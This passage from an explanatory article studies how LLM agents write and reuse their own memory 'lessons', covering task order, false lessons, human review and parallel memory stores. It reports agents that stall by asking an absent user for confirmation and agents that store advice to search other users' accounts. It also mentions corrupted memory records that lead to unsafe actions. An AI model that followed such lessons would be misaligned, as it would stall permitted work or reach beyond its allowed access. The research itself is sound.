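| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
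| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Without memory, the agent passed 54.8% of the WebArena tasks and 54.9% of the VisualWebArena tasks. Compared with this baseline, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena in the default order and lost an average of 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The gain could be chance (p = 0.23, or 0.07 with six runs). The loss is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared under both shuffles, but ReasoningBank did not lose points this way on VisualWebArena.

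The default order follows the tasks' numbers, and benchmark writers may well start with simple tasks. On some sets of tasks, the no-memory agent passed about 75% of the earliest ones and under 40% of those numbered above 150. An agent that follows the default order therefore gets easier tasks first, though nobody planned it. It can collect sound lessons from early successes before it reaches the tasks it fails, whereas an agent with a shuffled order may write many of its first lessons about failures.

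That explanation is plausible, but shuffling also separates similar tasks. *Hippo* (2026) describes a group of GitLab tasks numbered 168 to 172. In the first, the agent must find which of the user's projects have more than 100 stars, and the benchmark's answer is "N/A". In an early version of the Hippo system, the model that wrote the lessons could see this answer, and it advised the agent to return N/A if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for the next three tasks and returned N/A for each, although the right answers were project names. It failed all three in all eight attempts.

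A later version hid the answer from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. It stored a procedure for sorting the projects by stars, and the agent passed the same three tasks in all eight attempts. The developers had changed two things at once, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it suggests how much one lesson can affect results on similar tasks that follow it.

Other memory systems are less sensitive to order. *Evo-Memory* (2025) compared easy-to-hard with hard-to-easy task sequences and found that the ReMem agent, which keeps revising its memory, did well in both. Its highest success rate, 94%, came when the hard tasks were first.

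In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) found small effects of task order on the same two web benchmarks. They gave a memory to a small helper model that predicts an agent's next step so the software can prepare it in advance. With the full memory, the helper's accuracy varied across three task orders by 0.3 points on WebArena and 0.6 on VisualWebArena. On ALFWorld, it ranged from 38.0% to 42.4%, and a random order gave the best result.

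However, the helper predicted steps from recorded runs, so its memory never affected which runs it saw next. A false lesson could spoil a prediction, but it couldn't keep the agent from seeing evidence against it. The contrast with Ye and colleagues' results fits the idea that order matters mainly when memory shapes later experience. But the two studies can't settle this, because accuracy at predicting a step isn't comparable with success at a task.

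Later tasks can also undo early gains. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave eight agents five helpful tasks and then 100 others, and retested them on the same task along the way without letting the tests change their memory. With HippoRAG, one of the retrieval systems, later scores on programming tasks averaged 5.3 points below the score after the helpful start when most of the 100 tasks were also helpful, and 16.2 points below it when most of them interfered. On tool-use tasks, the two gaps were almost the same. An early advantage is therefore far from permanent in these systems, which suggests that false lessons can fade as well as true ones.

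### Lessons from incomplete instructions

To find out why shuffling hurt, Ye and colleagues read some of the stored lessons. Many recommended using an API, an interface through which programs exchange data directly. This is often sensible, but the agent could only operate a browser, and the model that wrote the lessons didn't have that information. The agents saved and retrieved such advice increasingly often as the runs went on. Another lesson, to ask the user for confirmation, appeared 26 times in three WebArena runs and 22 times in three VisualWebArena runs. No user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this lesson could wait until its time ran out.

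Vague tasks led to stranger lessons. In one WebArena task on a shopping site, the request was for something to relieve teeth grinding, and the expected answer was a mouth guard. The agent gave medical advice without visiting the shop, failed, and stored a lesson about collecting patient details before giving medical guidance. In another task, the agent correctly reported that the user had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the checker rejected the answer because the expected answer was "0". The agent then stored advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

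The lesson closest to "use the backup first" came from the map tasks. The agent had to check whether one can drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour, but the map page didn't display a route. The agent read both locations' coordinates from the page's URL and calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula. It added 30% for bends in the road and correctly answered yes. The store then held a lesson recommending coordinates as a "robust routing fallback".

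Whether an agent ever wrote this lesson depended on chance, and Ye and colleagues observed that agents that wrote it earlier retrieved it more often later. The retrieval count alone can't establish entrenchment, because an agent that stores the lesson earlier also has more tasks left in which to retrieve it. An agent that retrieves the lesson for a constant 20% of later map tasks will do so about 20 times if it stores the lesson after 10 of the 109 tasks, and about 10 times if it stores it after 60. The lesson reinforces itself only if the retrieval rate per task rises with use. For this to be an entrenched mistake, the retrievals would also have to make the agent fail more often, and Ye and colleagues didn't measure this lesson's effect.

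The experiments also tested whether better information would help the model that writes the lessons. One version showed it the benchmark's scoring criteria, another showed it which clicks and inputs had failed, and a third added instructions ruling out APIs, outside websites and requests for confirmation. Under the first shuffle, each change helped slightly, and all three together raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%. Under the second shuffle, the combination gained 1.1 points.

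Ye and colleagues calculate that these changes closed 31% of the loss. That figure fits a loss measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. The recovery is about 44% if the loss is measured from the score of the agent without memory. Either way, the agent would still have done better with its memory switched off. The scoring criteria also reveal parts of the right answer, and a company wouldn't have that information for everyday work. Any designer has access to error messages and a description of what the agent can do, and using them takes almost no extra resources.

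### Having people review stored lessons

Ye and colleagues call unchecked memories "unverified hypotheses" and recommend tools that let people find and correct wrong lessons in time. A reviewer who knows the system can reject the API lesson in seconds. "Use the backup first" is harder to judge because nothing in its wording is wrong, so the reviewer would need both exporters' records.

At three lessons per task, ReasoningBank could write 2,436 lessons in one WebArena run. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take about 20 hours, for a run that costs around $25 in model fees. Ye and colleagues read only some of the lessons.

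A designer could have software flag any lesson that mentions a tool the agent doesn't have, and send the lessons the agent retrieves most to human reviewers. Early lessons also deserve priority, since they can affect the most later tasks. A review after the first week would catch the lesson "use the backup first" before the agent bases many other entries on it.

### Thirteen agents on the same island

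An experiment at MIT connected a harmful false belief to its cause more directly. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on identical simulated islands for 30 hours, with no assigned goal. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the model's context, but the agent kept its notes. The agents' histories diverged widely. Most learned to climb onto platforms by combining a jump with a movement command. One never recorded the technique and never got onto a platform, even in later tests.

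The researchers then gave each agent measurable tasks and compared it with agents that had empty notes. Experience usually helped. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while the new ones got 3.5. But when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, two experienced agents did worse than every new one.

One of the weak builders had written in its notes that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this false belief, then ran the agent on each task five times with the edited notes and five times with the original ones. The agent built significantly taller towers with the edited notes. Since only the notes differed, this is good evidence that the false belief was doing harm.

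A false note doesn't always last, though. Another agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock couldn't be placed, but it later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to make new blocks. The experiment didn't rank the notes, so it can't show whether ranking them by score would have made either belief harder to correct.

Erasing a correct lesson had mixed effects. Without its note about throwing in mid-jump, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the high point, but it got more objects there overall because it resorted to carrying them. A test of a single lesson should therefore cover more than one task.

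### Growing several stores and keeping the better ones

If identical agents diverge by chance, a designer can use the divergence. The date-format agent had about a one-in-four chance of settling on the wrong format. If four separate stores each go wrong independently with that probability, the chance that all four do so is

0.25⁴ = 0.0039, or about 0.4%

Even if one store is good, the designer still has to recognise it. A simple vote among the four is right only 74% of the time, with a 21% chance of a tie and a 5% chance that at least three are wrong. Comparing outcomes helps much more. If one office uses the main exporter and another uses the backup, a few months of results will show which tool works better, without either agent having to explore.

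Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian tried this in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025). Five agents, each with its own store of successful runs, practised on the same tasks. After 10, 20, 40 tasks and so on, the system replaced the worst store with a copy of the best, judged by success since the last comparison. A second method selected individual runs instead, keeping for each task the one that had most often accompanied a success when an agent retrieved it as an example. The table shows the success rates on ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL (database questions) and Wordcraft (a game about combining objects).

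| Memory | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few human-written examples | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| One store of the agent's own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Keeping the better stores | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Keeping the better runs from all stores | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both methods | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Storing successes at all produced most of the improvement. Choosing between whole stores helped only on ALFWorld, and only by two points. Choosing individual runs did better on the other two benchmarks, probably because a poor store can still contain some very good runs. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the differences between stores partly to an early run's influence on many later ones, but they didn't separate this from other chance effects.

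Early comparisons between stores are unreliable. If one store succeeds on 80% of tasks and another on 60%, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the worse one succeeds more often over the first ten tasks. Copying then spreads its mistakes, and after enough copying all five stores may descend from one that got lucky. A designer could avoid this by waiting longer before the first comparison and leaving at least one store out of the copying. Five stores also need five times as many practice runs as one. An office with one export a day would have to divide those exports among the stores, so each would learn more slowly.

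The 0.4% figure also holds only if the stores go wrong independently. On the island, agents recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none. But the API lesson turned up across different kinds of websites, and GPT-5.4 failed the same 11 puzzles in all ten repetitions of Zhang and colleagues' rewriting experiment. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of misreading the task in the same way in every store, and independent accidents bring each store's total risk to 25%. The chance that all four are wrong is then about 10%, and adding more stores barely lowers it. Parallel stores protect against bad luck like Monday's, but better instructions or a different model are needed to correct a shared misunderstanding.

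### A direct test of entrenchment

The most direct test would be to plant the same false lesson early in some runs and late in others, vary the ranking rule, and track the lesson's rank, use and effect. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *The Compliance Trap* (2026), in which an agent sees a memory only at the first step of a task, at every step, or only from the third step on. The study compares each run with one that starts from the same conditions but has no memory. The comparison shows whether the memory changes the agent's first action and whether the agent recovers, but it covers a single task and doesn't vary the ranking.

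Other studies supply parts of the test's design. *StateWise* (2026) compared a correct, a corrupted and a missing memory record in 150 cases, with everything else fixed. Removing the corrupted record reduced unsafe actions but did little to restore task completion, because the agent still lacked the information it needed. The test should therefore include runs that replace the false lesson with a true one. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) borrows a method from psychology in which people learn to pair A with B, and later A with C.

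Lin and colleagues used a similar sequence with simulated trading tasks. The agent learned from three episodes under one market rule, then from two after the rule changed. None of the methods reliably revised the old rule, but two episodes may be too few to justify dropping it.

For the exporter agent, the researchers would decide in advance whether each exporter works on each simulated morning, and use the same schedule in every condition. In the early condition, the false lesson, "use the backup first", enters an empty store on day 1 with credit for one success, and "use the main exporter first" enters two days later. In the late condition, the agent has already followed the main-exporter lesson for 60 exports when the false lesson enters on day 61. The false lesson should include reasons, worded as a model would write them, because some models in the *Lessons from Luck* experiment ignored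 orders given without reasons. The results on urns and greedy choice suggest the following outcomes.

| Ranking rule | False lesson planted on day 1 | False lesson planted on day 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice between the two lessons | Agent uses it half the time | Agent uses it half the time |
| Most uses first | Keeps first place | Agent never uses it |
| Highest success share first | Usually loses first place, but sometimes keeps it | Gets a short trial, then loses |
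| Success share with a bonus for few trials | Loses first place eventually | Loses first place eventually |

The researchers should compare early and late lessons at the same age, say 200 exports after planting, because otherwise the early lessons have more time to collect uses. They should also subtract the difference between early and late lessons under random choice from the difference under each ranking rule. A language model may favour older lessons for reasons unrelated to scores, such as their position in the prompt, and the subtraction removes that effect. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) found that memory made agents repeat earlier decisions more than people do in psychological games, so some persistence is likely even without ranking.

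To measure the harm, the researchers could copy each memory store at the end, erase the false lesson from one copy, and run the agent with each copy on the same mornings. If the agent still starts with the backup when it uses the edited copy, other entries must be preserving the mistake.

Three runs per condition would be far too few. If an early lesson keeps its lead in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that none of the three runs would show it. Reliably distinguishing a 30% rate from a 10% rate takes about 60 runs per condition. With four ranking rules and two planting times, that comes to roughly 110,000 exports. At the three cents per task that Ye and colleagues paid on WebArena, the experiment would cost about $3,400.
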